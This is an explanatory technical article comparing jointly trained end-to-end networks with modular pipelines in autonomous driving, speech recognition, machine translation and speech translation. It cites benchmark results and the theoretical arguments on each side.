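Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, combines joint training with readable outputs. Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes a large model whose components exchange embeddings (learned arrays of numbers). During training, gradients flow through the whole system. The model also produces compact descriptions of objects, their attributes and the layout of the road. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* concludes that Waymo's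 commercial fleet now runs on a model trained end to end, as Tesla's does. EMMA, an earlier Waymo research prototype, mapped camera data directly to driving outputs, but its developers reported poor spatial reasoning and heavy computing requirements.

Waymo (2026) later explained that it was moving to fewer models without merging everything into what it calls a black box. A separate onboard AI system checks every trajectory the main system proposes, which Waymo considers essential for cars that drive without a human ready to take over. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, told Axios (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026) that competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks. Waymo has a commercial interest in that conclusion, since a slow route to safe driving favours the company that started early. Its design still shows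 that a developer can train components jointly and keep some readable outputs.

In UniAD and in Waymo's model, the planner can use learned numbers that contain more than these readable outputs, so the outputs don't limit the information available to the planner the way a pipeline's list of boxes does. But an engineer who reads them doesn't see everything that may have shaped the plan. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn (2025), in *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, tried to make the learned numbers easier to interpret. They rewarded a camera-only model for concentrating on distinct regions of the image, and report fewer infractions and more completed routes in a simulator than the leading systems they compared it with. Their method shows which regions influenced a command, which is less informative than a list of the objects the model detected.

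### Why the final goal may not be enough

Most of the technical objections to end-to-end training are about training the components only on the final result, which is a separate decision from connecting them so that gradients can flow.

In *Limits of End-to-End Learning*, Glasmachers (2017) built a module with 94 adjustable numbers that had to reproduce one of ten symbols after passing it through a bottleneck of four units. One module learned this easily, but when he stacked several and trained them together, each extra module raised the training effort roughly tenfold. With five modules, eight of ten runs had not succeeded after a billion gradient calculations. He then stacked the same modules on a network that recognised handwritten digits with about 99.3 percent accuracy. With two added modules, only three of ten runs learned to recognise all ten digits, and with four, no run learned anything.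 Glasmachers explains that an untrained module distorts the gradients passing through it, so while every module is untrained, none receives gradients that point in a useful direction. Credit assignment can therefore fail even when every derivative exists.

His evidence comes from deliberately awkward toy networks, and his position paper offers no replacement method. He concedes that training one layer at a time usually gives worse results than end-to-end training. UniAD and Waymo's model show that much larger systems can learn jointly, so the breakdown he describes doesn't happen in every system. It does explain why developers often give the parts something to learn from besides the final result.

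Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah compared training two networks on the final answer alone with training them on intermediate labels as well. Each example was a set of small images, each showing a line sloping up or down, and the answer depended on whether the number of downward lines was odd or even. One network scored each image and the other combined the scores. Trained on the final answer alone, the pair succeeded with one or two images but failed completely with three or more, even after 20,000 steps. When the researchers also labeled the slope of each line, the same pair learned within 2,500 steps.

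Suppose that early in training, the first network reads each line correctly 55 percent of the time. With four images, working out the slope of one line from an odd-or-even answer requires relying on the network's readings of the other three. The inferred slope is then right about 50.05 percent of the time, barely better than guessing, whereas a label for that line is always right. The researchers also proved that, in an idealized version of their task, the useful signal in the gradient shrinks exponentially as the number of images grows.

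Intermediate labels can also reduce the number of examples a learner needs. Consider a chain of ten stages, each following one of 1,024 possible rules. Identifying one rule takes ten bits of information, so identifying all ten takes 100. A yes-or-no final answer provides at most one bit, so the learner needs at least 100 examples. If each example also shows the yes-or-no result of every stage, it provides up to ten bits, and ten examples could be enough.

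Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, prove a related result for models that apply one rule repeatedly, adding a symbol at each of T steps. It covers rule families with finite VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns a family can fit. If the training examples show every step, the number needed doesn't grow with T. If they show only the final symbol, the number can stay constant, grow in proportion to T or grow at almost any rate in between, depending on the family. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) shows that for some simple models, learning from final answers is computationally intractable under standard assumptions, even though learning the next step is easy.

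These are worst cases, and the opposite can also happen. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) constructs families of rules in which the individual steps take many examples to learn, but the final symbol is always the same. A learner that only has to predict the final answer needs no examples, so labelling the steps would be unnecessary. More generally, a learner doesn't need to identify the rule of a stage that doesn't affect the result.

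*End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) presents UAD, a driving system trained without the hand-drawn three-dimensional labels that such networks usually learn from. In open-loop tests, its planned paths led to a collision within three seconds 0.43 percent of the time, compared with 0.71 percent for UniAD, and it ran 3.4 times as fast. The two networks differ in more than their labels, so the comparison doesn't show how much the labels help. But it is evidence against the idea that a driving network must learn the categories that people would choose.

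### Checking a system that rarely fails

Testing a system that must almost never fail also takes a great deal of data. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016) wrote about this problem in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*, on behalf of Mobileye, which sells driver-assistance technology. To check that a system fails at most once in a billion situations, testers must observe something like a billion situations. With many fewer, they would probably see no failures even if the true rate were twice as high. Training such a system probably takes far more examples than testing it.

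Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua argue that meaningful modules reduce the data needed for testing. Suppose an accident requires three detection methods to miss the same vehicle, and each method misses one vehicle in a million. If the misses are nearly independent, the chance of all three missing it is about 10⁻¹⁸, and testers need only enough data to establish the three individual rates. By their formula, ten million examples with no misses would be enough to show with 99 percent confidence that the combined rate is at most about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁷.

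The shortcut works only if the modules fail independently. If two detection methods each miss one vehicle in a million, but 1% of one method's misses are shared by the other, perhaps because of heavy snow, they fail together once in 100 million situations. That is 10,000 times as often as independence would predict. Confirming that joint failures are as rare as the formula requires means looking for extremely rare events, which the modules were supposed to make unnecessary. The shortcut also requires redundancy, so that an accident happens only if every method fails. In a simple chain from perception to planning, a single failure can be enough to cause one.

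The same argument applies to a jointly trained system if a separate component checks its output, as Waymo's onboard validation layer does. The gain again depends on how often the checker and the driving model make the same mistake, which they are more likely to do if they learned from similar data.

Joint training makes it harder to rely on earlier tests. Separate testing and replacement depend on fixed interfaces, as Ullrich and colleagues explain, and on each module meeting its specification. Retraining a whole network on a new objective may change every component, so an earlier test of the detector may not apply to the retrained one in the car. Ullrich and colleagues expect separate validation to become insufficient in modular systems too, as prediction and planning increasingly depend on each other. Circular reasoning between modules may then produce unwanted behaviour even when every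 value that crosses an interface is within its permitted range.

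## What happened when speech recognition and translation moved from pipelines to single networks?

Speech recognition and machine translation relied on pipelines for decades, until single networks overtook them in the second half of the 2010s. Researchers often tested the old and new designs on the same recordings or sentences, so these fields offer some of the clearest measurements of how much accuracy a pipeline loses. Single networks did worse in the early comparisons and continued to do worse where training data was scarce. Several of the systems that eventually did better still used parts of the old pipeline.

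### The old speech recogniser

*End-to-End Speech Recognition* (Prabhavalkar, Hori and colleagues, 2023) divides the classical recogniser into feature extraction, an acoustic model, a language model and a search, or decoder. Feature extraction measured the sound's energy at different frequencies, typically every 10 milliseconds. The acoustic model scored how well each set of measurements, called a frame, fitted each speech sound. It used a hidden Markov model, which represents a word as a chain of states and handles slow speech by staying in a state for longer. This model assumes that a frame depends only on the current state, so it does not account for what links distant frames, such as the speaker's voice. Engineers added separate procedures to adapt to each speaker.

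A pronunciation dictionary linked the acoustic model to the language model. It listed one or a few pronunciations for each word as strings of phonemes, the distinct sounds of a language, and engineers finalized it before training began. The language model estimated the probability of a word sequence from text alone. A common version, the 5-gram, predicts each word from only the four preceding words. The decoder searched for the word sequence with the best combined score. Because "their" and "there" sound the same, the decoder relied on the language model's score to choose between them.

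This design mostly avoided the early decision that spoiled the doctor's dictation, because the decoder weighed the sound and the language together before it chose any words. The pipeline's main weakness was its training. Lüscher, Beck and colleagues (2019) built a late and very strong system of this kind at RWTH Aachen University, described in *RWTH ASR Systems for LibriSpeech*. They began by spreading the sounds of each transcript evenly over its recording, which is wrong but good enough to fit a crude acoustic model. That model produced a better alignment, which they used to train a better model, and they repeated this over several rounds. They used the last alignment to label each frame with its sound, and trained a neural network on those labels. Engineers call this combination of a neural network and a hidden Markov model a hybrid.

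Each generation of models trained on labels predicted by the previous one, and only the final round of training, on whole sentences, came close to optimizing the measure the developers cared about. Accuracy also depended on choices that had little to do with speech, such as how many classes to use for sounds in context. With about 12,000 classes, Lüscher and colleagues got a word error rate of 4.4 percent on their easier test, compared with 5.8 percent with about 9,000 classes and 5.4 percent with about 20,000.

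### Learning without aligned labels

In 2006 Alex Graves and colleagues proposed connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which removes the need to label each frame. For every frame, the network gives a probability to each letter and to a special blank symbol. To turn a sequence of these symbols into text, the software merges repeats and then deletes the blanks. In a ten-frame example from Prabhavalkar and colleagues, the sequence s, blank, blank, e, e, blank, e, e, blank, blank becomes "see", because the blank between the two pairs of e's keeps them from merging into one e.

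Many sequences produce the same text, and CTC adds up the probabilities of all of them. Take a recording of two frames whose transcript is the single letter "a". Suppose the network gives "a" a probability of 0.6 in the first frame and 0.5 in the second, and gives the rest to the blank. Three sequences produce the right text:

- "a" in both frames: 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30
- "a" and then a blank: 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30
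- a blank and then "a": 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20

Training raises the transcript's total probability, here 0.80, so nobody has to decide which frame the letter belongs to. This helps with English spelling, since no part of the sound of "knife" corresponds to the k. A network that outputs letters also doesn't need a pronunciation dictionary.

CTC chooses each frame's output independently of the others, given the audio, so the letters already written can't influence the next one. *Speech Recognition with Deep Recurrent Neural Networks* (2013) therefore classes it as an acoustic-only model, and *End-to-End Attention-based Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (2015) reports that it improves greatly when developers add a language model. Graves's 2012 transducer has a second network that reads the letters written so far. The transducer learns a language model from the transcripts as it learns the sounds,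 and it can write words while the person is still speaking.

*End-to-end Continuous Speech Recognition using Attention-based Recurrent NN* (2014) applied an attention-based encoder-decoder to speech. The encoder turns the recording into a sequence of number lists. The decoder writes the transcript one symbol at a time, and before each symbol it calculates how much weight to give every part of the recording, so the network doesn't sum over alignments between recording and transcript. Because the decoder uses the whole recording, the ordinary version can't start transcribing until the speaker has finished.

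In *Exploring Neural Transducers for End-to-End Speech Recognition* (2017), Battenberg, Chen and colleagues at Baidu tested transducers and attention models on telephone conversations. Using only their built-in language models, both outperformed the best published CTC systems that had an external one.

### Single networks against Google's pipelines

For several years, Google compared the two designs on its own voice searches. *Listen, Attend and Spell* (2015) introduced an attention-based network that wrote transcripts letter by letter, without a dictionary or a language model. The network's word error rate was 14.1 percent, compared with 8.0 percent for Google's hybrid system on the same recordings.

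Two years later, *State-of-the-art Speech Recognition With Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (Chiu, Sainath and colleagues, 2017) reported a word error rate of 5.6 percent for an improved network of this type, compared with 6.7 percent for Google's best conventional system. On dictation, the rates were 4.1 and 5.0 percent. The training set contained 15 million utterances, about 12,500 hours of speech.

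Chiu and colleagues started with a network that output letters and had an error rate of 9.2 percent. Outputting pieces of words instead lowered the rate to 9.0 percent, and letting the network attend to several places at once lowered it to 8.0 percent. Three changes to the training procedure then brought it to 6.7 percent, equal to the conventional pipeline's rate. Training the network to minimize the expected number of word errors lowered it further, to 5.8 percent.

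An error count has no useful gradient, as explained earlier, but the expected number of errors does, because it depends on the probabilities the network assigns to different transcripts. Suppose the network gives equal probability to two transcripts, one with one error and one with three. The expected number of errors is two. If training raises the better transcript's probability to 60 percent and lowers the other's to 40, the expected number falls to 1.8. *Minimum Word Error Rate Training for Attention-based Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2017) found that a network that outputs letters matched a conventional system on voice search when trained this way.

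The next comparison was on phones, where the recogniser had to be small. In *Streaming End-to-end Speech Recognition For Mobile Devices*, He, Sainath and colleagues (2018) compared a 120-megabyte transducer with a 130-megabyte pipeline made up of a CTC phoneme model, a 500,000-word dictionary and two language models. The transducer's error rate was 6.8 percent on voice search, against 9.3 percent for the pipeline, and 4.0 percent on dictation, against 5.3 percent. The pipeline's CTC model was also a neural network, so the comparison was between one jointly trained network and a set of separate components.

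That pipeline was still a smaller version of what Google ran on its servers. Sainath, He and colleagues (2020) compared a phone-sized system with the full server version in *A Streaming On-Device End-to-End Model...*. The phone system had an error rate of 6.1 percent, compared with 6.6 percent for the server version. It was also slightly faster at detecting that the user had stopped speaking. It took up 0.18 gigabytes, while the server version took up about 87, including 80 for a single language model.

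### Where the hybrid still won

Results were different on LibriSpeech, a public collection of about 960 hours of people reading audiobooks. Lüscher and colleagues carefully developed both hybrid systems and attention-based networks, and scored them on an easier test, "clean", and a harder one, "other". Their best hybrid had error rates of 2.3 percent on "clean" and 5.0 percent on "other". Their table gives 2.8 and 9.3 percent for the best attention-based network. The paper's text gives 3.2 and 9.9 percent, which the table lists for a weaker language model. With either set of figures, the hybrid made slightly more than half as many errors as the attention-based network on the harder test.

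They also trained simpler versions on only 100 hours of speech. On the clean test, the hybrid's error rate was 5.8 percent and the attention network's was 14.7 percent. Training on the full 960 hours nearly closed that gap, with rates of 4.4 and 4.8 percent, but on the other test the hybrid still had the lower rate, 10.0 percent against 15.4. The hybrid had a language model in these runs and the attention network did not, so some of the hybrid's advantage came from written text.

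He and colleagues had estimated that single networks could beat hybrids when trained on more than 10,000 hours of speech. That rough threshold fits both results, since Google's training sets were above it and LibriSpeech is far below it. In the same spring as the Aachen experiments, *SpecAugment* (Park, Chan and colleagues, 2019) made a small training set go further by hiding random bands of frequencies and stretches of time, so that the network never trained on quite the same version of a recording twice. An attention-based network trained this way had an error rate of 5.8 percent on the harder LibriSpeech test, against 7.5 for the previous best hybrid. The Aachen hybrid then achieved a lower error rate without augmentation, and *The RWTH ASR System for TED-LIUM Release 2* (2020) applied the same technique to a hybrid.

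The content of the extra data matters as well as the amount. Sainath and colleagues found that their transducer did worse than the conventional pipeline on most of their tests of accented English, because the pipeline had a large pronunciation dictionary. Adding speech from eight other English-speaking countries made up for most of this disadvantage. The transducer's error rate on Indian English fell from 24.7 to 17.8 percent, compared with the pipeline's 23.9. The two systems were then equal on Kenyan English, and the pipeline kept a small lead on South African English.

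### From phrase tables to attention

Machine translation went through a similar change slightly earlier. Phrase-based translation, the usual form of statistical translation, combined several components that developers estimated separately. A phrase table listed short word sequences with their possible translations and a probability for each. To build it, developers used another program to guess which words corresponded in large collections of translated sentences, then counted how often phrases were paired. A language model scored how natural the output sounded. The decoder cut the source sentence into phrases, tried different translations and orders, and kept the version with the best combined score.

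Suppose such a system has to translate "The bank that my grandfather and his brothers bought for the fishing has collapsed" into French. The table's entry for "the bank" probably favours the financial meaning. The word that would correct this, "fishing", is too far from "bank" for a short phrase to include both, or for a language model that looks back only a few words to connect them.

An encoder-decoder with attention reads the whole sentence before translating it. For each word, the encoder produces a list of numbers that also reflects the surrounding words. For each word of the translation, the network assigns the source words weights that add up to one and takes the weighted sum of their lists. If it gives "bank" a weight of 0.7 and "fishing" 0.3, both affect the next word. Training adjusts every part of the network toward one objective, a higher probability of the correct translation.

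Jointly trained networks did not outperform pipelines at first. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) compared systems on a standard English-to-French test using BLEU, which measures out of 100 how closely the word sequences in a translation match those in a human one. A phrase-based system scored 37.0 and an early six-layer network scored 31.5. The paper's own network scored 38.95. It had eight layers in both its encoder and decoder, attention, and a vocabulary of word pieces from which it could build rare words.

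Google then compared this network with the phrase-based system it was using in production. For each language pair, the researchers drew 500 random sentences from Wikipedia and news websites. People fluent in both languages saw translations of each sentence from the old system, the new one and a human translator side by side, and scored each translation from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect). A score of 4 meant that a translation kept most of the meaning but might have some grammar mistakes. The table rounds the average scores to two decimal places, but Google calculated the percentages from the unrounded averages.

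| Languages | Phrase-based | Neural | Human | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 4.89 | 5.43 | 5.50 | 87% |
| English to French | 4.93 | 5.30 | 5.50 | 64% |
| English to Chinese | 4.04 | 4.59 | 4.99 | 58% |
| Spanish to English | 4.87 | 5.19 | 5.37 | 63% |
| French to English | 5.05 | 5.34 | 5.40 | 83% |
| Chinese to English | 3.69 | 4.26 | 4.64 | 60% |

Google summarized this as a reduction in translation errors of about 60 percent. The percentages measure how much of the gap between the old system and human translators the new one closed, not how many fewer mistakes raters counted. Scores rose by 0.3 to 0.6 points, and human translations averaged only about 5. Wu, Schuster and colleagues also warned that the sentences were short and isolated and that raters didn't always fully understand them.

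In a separate test, training the network further to directly raise its BLEU score increased the score from 40.35 to 41.16, but the human rating slipped from 4.46 to 4.44. The sample was small, but the result illustrates that "training on the final objective" usually means training on a stand-in for it, as Gwern argued about tools.

### The data threshold in translation

Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, measured how much data neural translation needed. They trained phrase-based and neural systems to translate English into Spanish on the same sentences, starting with 1/1024 of a collection of 385.7 million English words and doubling the amount each time. With the smallest share, about 0.4 million words, the neural system had a BLEU score of 1.6 and the phrase-based system 16.4. The neural system caught up at roughly 15 million words. It led 25.7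 to 24.7 at 24.1 million words and 31.1 to 28.4 with the full collection.

Koehn and Knowles then gave the phrase-based system a language model built from two billion words of Spanish. With the full collection, its score rose to 30.4, closing most of the gap with the neural system. A pipeline can use this extra text easily because its language model needs no translations, whereas an ordinary single network learns from paired examples. The need for paired examples was a bigger problem in speech translation, where *Speech Translation and the End-to-End Promise* (Sperber and Paulik, 2020) points to a shortage of recordings paired with translations.

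The neural system's mistakes were also harder to notice. When trained on the least data, it translated a headline about a Republican strategy against Obama's re-election into fluent Spanish about a coordinating body and self-determination. Koehn and Knowles saw the same problem when they tested systems on a kind of text the systems hadn't been trained on. A neural system trained only on translations of the Koran translated the German for "Look around you" as "Take heed of your own souls." A phrase-based system trained on medical texts produced "Schaue by dich around", which any reader could see was wrong because it left words in German.

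Neural systems deleted more words than the phrase-based system, an estimated 3,769 out of 64,379, against 2,274. They were better at translating words that had never appeared in training (60.1 percent correct, against 53.2), but worse on sentences longer than about 60 word pieces.

The crossover point was measured on one language pair, with a neural toolkit run mostly on default settings, so it may not apply generally. *Exploring Benefits of Transfer Learning in Neural Machine Translation* (2020) converts it to about a million sentence pairs and notes that researchers usually call language pairs with less data than that low-resource. *Revisiting Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation* (2019) re-examined how badly neural systems do with little data.

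### How much came from joint training?

Neural networks greatly improved these systems without any change to the interfaces between components. In the Aachen hybrid, replacing the older statistical acoustic model with a neural network lowered the error rate from 8.4 to 4.4 percent on the clean test and from 23.1 to 10.0 percent on the harder one. The pipeline still had its dictionary, its separate language model and its chain of guessed alignments. Replacing the 4-gram language model with a neural one then lowered the error rate on the harder test from 8.8 to 5.5 percent. Much of the progress of the 2010s came from better components, so comparing a modern single network with a pipeline from 2010 would greatly exaggerate the effect of merging them.

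Two of Google's experiments come closer to isolating the effect of training for the final result. In one, switching to training on expected word errors cut the error rate of Chiu and colleagues' system from 6.7 to 5.8 percent, a reduction of about 13 percent. This doesn't fully isolate the effect either, because conventional systems had their own sentence-level training.

In the other experiment, Sainath and colleagues first used a separately trained detector to close the microphone when a user stopped speaking. It sometimes cut people off when they paused, or before the recogniser had finished writing. The error rate was 7.4 percent, with a typical delay of 450 milliseconds. They then trained the recogniser to predict the end of the request itself and kept the old detector as a supplement. This joint training reduced the error rate to 6.8 percent, removing about 8 percent of the errors,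 and cut the delay to 430 milliseconds. The recogniser had information about whether the words so far made a complete request, which the separate detector lacked.

Both gains are much smaller than the near-halving from better acoustic models, but joint training also made the systems simpler and far smaller, which let them run on a phone.

The effect of computation is harder to isolate. He et al. reported that moving training to Google's specialised chips and using larger batches lowered errors by only 1 to 4 percent. But the translation network needed six days on 96 graphics processors for the English-French test alone, and Google's production data was hundreds of times larger. Without that hardware, nobody could have trained it on enough text to pass the threshold. More data and more computation both seem to have been necessary for the switch, and it is probably a mistake to credit each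 with a fixed share of the improvement.

### What survived, and where the fields stand now

Prabhavalkar and colleagues define end-to-end speech recognition strictly, as joint training and recognition without separately obtained sources of knowledge. Google's winning systems didn't quite meet that definition. Chiu and colleagues' network passed an n-best list to an external 80-gigabyte language model, which lowered the error rate from 5.8 to 5.6 percent. In Sainath and colleagues' system, a transducer passed a lattice of candidates to a second network that could also use the audio, and this lowered the error rate from 6.8 to 6.1 percent. They also used a conventional recogniser to mark where speech ended in the training recordings.

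Text normalization, which turns spoken forms such as "two twenty one b" into "221b", still needed separate work. The old pipeline used handwritten rules. He and colleagues wanted their transducer to write numbers directly, but when a user said "double three" it sometimes wrote the word "double". On a set of synthetic recordings of numbers, its error rate was 22.8 percent, against 6.8 percent for the pipeline. After they trained it on five million spoken examples generated by a speech synthesiser, the rate fell to 4.3 percent. They also added an external list of the user's contacts and songs at recognition time, much as conventional systems did. The list cut the error rate on real requests to call or message someone from 15.9 to 6.4 percent.

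Single networks now dominate speech recognition. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared 86 systems on 12 datasets. Encoders that combine attention with convolution, paired with attention-based decoders, had the best average accuracy. CTC and a transducer variant were less accurate but faster, so they suited long recordings better. *Position* (2026) describes the leaderboard as a response to the dominance of short English recordings in earlier tests. The leaderboard also standardizes text before scoring. This matters because error rates are now so low that spelling can affect them. Lüscher and colleagues had already found that a mismatch between "I am" and "I'm" counted as an error.

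Separate language models have returned in a new role. *Boosting CTC-Based ASR Using LLM-Based Intermediate Loss Regularization* (2025) uses a large language model to guide the training of a CTC recogniser, and reports a word error rate of 1.74 percent on the clean LibriSpeech test, against 1.96 without it and 2.3 for the Aachen hybrid of 2019. *Self-Speculative Decoding for LLM-based ASR with CTC Encoder Drafts* (2026) covers recognisers that join a speech encoder to a language model, and uses draft text from the encoder to speed up the language model. Research on hybrids also continues, and *A Comparative Analysis on ASR System Combination* (2025) studies how to combine one with attention, CTC and transducer models.

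In translation, neural networks have replaced phrase-based systems in the main commercial services, and general-purpose language models now also translate. Many languages still have too little data. *Enhancing Neural Machine Translation of Low-Resource Languages* (2024) calls accurate translation for them an active area of research. Some have almost no translated text outside religious or legal documents, and others lack native speakers to judge the results. Developers try to make up for the lack of data by training one network on many languages, or by starting from a network already trained on a language with more text.

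## Do speech systems that skip the transcript beat those that use one?

In speech translation, a pipeline transcribes the recording and then translates the text, while a direct model goes straight from the recording to the translation. Direct models generally haven't beaten pipelines, even though single networks took over both speech recognition and text translation in the 2010s. The evidence is also mixed for systems that answer questions about a recording or hold a spoken conversation.

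### What a transcript leaves out

A transcript keeps the words and little else. A sarcastic "Great, another meeting" looks enthusiastic in writing. Without speaker labels, "I'll pay" followed by "No, I'll pay" could be two people arguing over a bill or one person repeating themselves. A transcript also hides the recogniser's uncertainty, for example between "fifteen" and "fifty", and the speaker's uncertainty if the software deletes hesitations.

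Sperber and Paulik give examples in which the missing information changes a translation. Depending on intonation, "Will you have cheese or jam?" either mentions two examples from a longer list or asks the listener to choose between the two, and the Japanese translations differ. "This is my niece, Lucy" may introduce a niece named Lucy or introduce the niece to Lucy, and these also have different Japanese translations.

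Developers could restore some of this lost information by adding speaker labels, punctuation or notes on tone, but they have to decide in advance what is worth recording. Translating what speakers convey through tone is also difficult in general. Ward, de Korte and colleagues (2026) report in *The Interspeech 2026 Challenge on Transfer of Pragmatic Intent in Speech-to-Speech Translation* that the best system scored 1.2 points below humans on a five-point scale.

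### Four problems in speech translation

Sperber and Paulik trace three problems of the pipeline to three shortcuts in one formula. Let A be the audio, T a possible transcript and Y a translation. The probability of the translation given the audio is:

P(Y|A) = the sum, over every possible T, of P(Y|T,A) × P(T|A)

The exact calculation sums over every possible transcript, weights each by how well it fits the audio, and still uses the audio when translating. A pipeline replaces P(Y|T,A) with P(Y|T), so the translator never uses the audio. This is the information loss in the cheese and jam example.

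The pipeline also takes its two probabilities from separately trained models. The recogniser may write unpunctuated, rambling speech, while the translator learned from edited text. Sperber and Paulik call this mismatched source language. Finally, the pipeline makes an early decision by keeping only the most likely transcript. Engineers can reduce the harm by giving the translator a lattice of alternative transcripts, or by training it on text with simulated recognition errors. Sperber and Paulik suggest testing whether early decisions are to blame by checking whether models that avoid them gain most on recordings that are hard to hear.

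Their fourth problem, which affects direct models, is data efficiency, or how much accuracy a system gains from a given amount of extra training data. Translated recordings are scarce, so developers also train direct models on transcribed speech and translated text. That can bring back the pipeline's weaknesses. For example, training on translated text may make a model less sensitive to intonation, because text contains none.

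*End-to-End Spoken Grammatical Error Correction* (Qian, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model correcting the grammar of language learners' speech directly from audio matched and often beat pipelines that transcribe the speech first. However, the direct model had learned mostly from a pipeline's output. The researchers had only 77 hours of labelled recordings, which they expanded to more than 2,500 hours by having a recogniser transcribe unlabelled speech and a text model correct the transcripts. The direct model also improved when they gave it a cleaned-up transcript along with the audio.

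### Pipelines at the IWSLT evaluations

The International Conference on Spoken Language Translation (IWSLT) regularly evaluates research groups' systems on shared tasks. Sperber and Paulik note that a fairly simple pipeline with up-to-date components won its 2019 speech translation task. In *Hearing to Translate* (2025), Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues say that pipelines again outperformed direct models in the 2024 and 2025 evaluations, especially pipelines that joined a strong recogniser to a large language model.

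Papi and colleagues also ran their own tests of 12 pipelines, four conventional direct models and six speech language models, which are large language models with an added audio encoder that lets them take in sound as well as text. The tests covered 13 language pairs and conditions such as noise, accents, hesitations and long recordings. Pipelines were the most reliable overall. Most of the recent speech language models matched or beat them in some settings, while the conventional direct models trailed both. Having a large language model apparently mattered more than whether that model worked from a transcript. Such a model has already learned a great deal from text, which helps make up for the shortage of translated recordings.

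Papi and colleagues scored the translations with automatic quality estimators, which may have slightly favoured pipelines. *HydraQE* (2026) explains that such estimators mostly judge text, so using them on speech requires transcribing it first. They would probably give a translation little credit for conveying the speaker's tone.

Pipelines that use a transcript were still competitive in 2026. The MLLP-VRAIN research group entered one for simultaneous translation, and *MLLP-VRAIN UPV system for the IWSLT 2026 Simultaneous Speech Translation task* (2026) cites the success of pipelines the year before as a reason for that choice.

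The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology entered both a direct model and a transcript-based pipeline in the 2026 instruction-following tracks, where one system must carry out several tasks on request. *Multilingual Long-Form Speech Instruction Following* (Ugan, Züfle et al., 2026) gives the official scores. The direct model was Qwen2.5-Omni. The pipeline passed transcripts to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a text model from the same family, and the team trained both models on largely the same data. In the table, COMET estimates translation quality and BERTScore measures how close an answer's meaning is to that of a reference answer. The "unseen task" was a surprise task of estimating translation quality.

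| Task | Short clips, direct | Short clips, pipeline | Long recordings, direct | Long recordings, pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation (COMET) | 0.844 | 0.838 | 0.751 | 0.843 |
| Question answering (BERTScore) | 0.484 | 0.448 | 0.427 | 0.344 |
| Transcription (word error rate) | 7.4% | 17.0% | 26.9% | 6.4% |
| Unseen task (accuracy) | 0% | 72.2% | 0% | 72.2% |

On short clips, the direct model beat the pipeline at every task except the unseen one. On long recordings, it did much worse than the pipeline at transcription and translation. Fifteen minutes of audio takes about 22,500 tokens in this model. A transcript of that audio, at 150 words a minute, would take roughly 3,000, so the pipeline's language model has far less to process.

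Ugan and colleagues tested whether recording length was the cause by cutting the recordings of a development test into segments. The direct model's word error rate fell from 37.7 to 11.7 percent, and its translation score rose from 73.9 to 80.6 out of 100. But its question answering got much worse, presumably because many answers depend on more than one segment.

The pipeline was worse than the direct model at answering questions about long recordings, even though only 6.4 percent of the words in its transcripts were wrong. Ugan and colleagues suggest that transcription errors and lost audio information were responsible, but with so few errors, errors alone seem unlikely to explain the whole gap. They also concede that the training data, which they had prepared for the direct model, may not have suited the pipeline.

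Although the direct model scored zero on the unseen task, direct models can learn to estimate translation quality. *HydraQE* describes one trained specifically for this, which outperformed pipelines that judged transcripts.

### Are speech language models pipelines in disguise?

A speech language model receives the tone of voice that a transcript omits, but it may not use it. Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, investigated this by defining the acoustic surplus of a task:

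acoustic surplus = I(A;Y) − I(T;Y)

Here Y is the right answer, and the surplus is how much more information the audio contains about Y than the transcript does. The surplus can't be negative, by the data processing inequality. It should be close to zero for identifying the topic of a news story, since the words are enough, and larger for detecting sarcasm.

Billa hypothesizes that when the surplus is about zero, a speech language model and a pipeline containing the same language model will give the same answer to each question, including the same wrong answers. A zero surplus means that an ideal reader of the transcript would do as well as an ideal listener, but two imperfect systems could still make different mistakes, so the hypothesis doesn't follow from the definition alone. In effect, it predicts that speech language models work by transcribing internally.

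A comparison must use the same language model in both systems to isolate the effect of skipping the transcript. Qwen2-Audio, for example, contains Qwen2-7B. If its answers differed from those of a pipeline built on the newer Qwen2.5-7B, the cause could be how it handles audio or the difference in reasoning between the two language models.

Billa tested four speech language models: Ultravox, Qwen2-Audio, Phi-4-Multimodal and Gemini 2.0 Flash. For each of the first three, he built a pipeline that transcribed speech with OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper and fed the transcript to the language model inside the speech model. He couldn't do this for Gemini, which is available only through an API. He also built two pipelines with Qwen2.5-7B, one using a large version of Whisper and the other a small one.

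Four of the six tasks, covering trivia, news topics, sentiment and commonsense questions, should need only the words, and Billa used synthetic voices for them. The other two, recognising emotions in dialogue from the television series *Friends* and detecting sarcasm in television clips, used the actors' own voices. He left trivia out of the agreement analysis because its answers are open-ended.

### How often the systems agree

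Billa measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two systems would reach by chance. Suppose two systems sort 100 news stories into four equally common topics and agree on 95. Chance alone would produce about 25 agreements, so kappa is (95 − 25) / (100 − 25), or 0.93.

Agreement between Ultravox and its matching pipeline, measured by kappa, was 0.93 on news topics, 0.78 on commonsense questions and 0.75 on sentiment. On commonsense questions, kappa fell to 0.65 when the pipeline used a different language model, and that mismatch would have made the two designs look more different than they are. When both systems got a news topic wrong, they chose the same wrong topic 96 percent of the time, compared with about 33 percent by chance. In 81 percent of those shared errors, the transcription was correct, so the mistake came from the language model's reasoning.

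Qwen2-Audio behaved less like its pipeline, with kappas between 0.54 and 0.85 on the same three tasks. Matching the pipeline's language model to Qwen2-Audio's even lowered their agreement on sentiment, from 0.62 to 0.54. Billa therefore treats equivalence between speech models and pipelines as a matter of degree.

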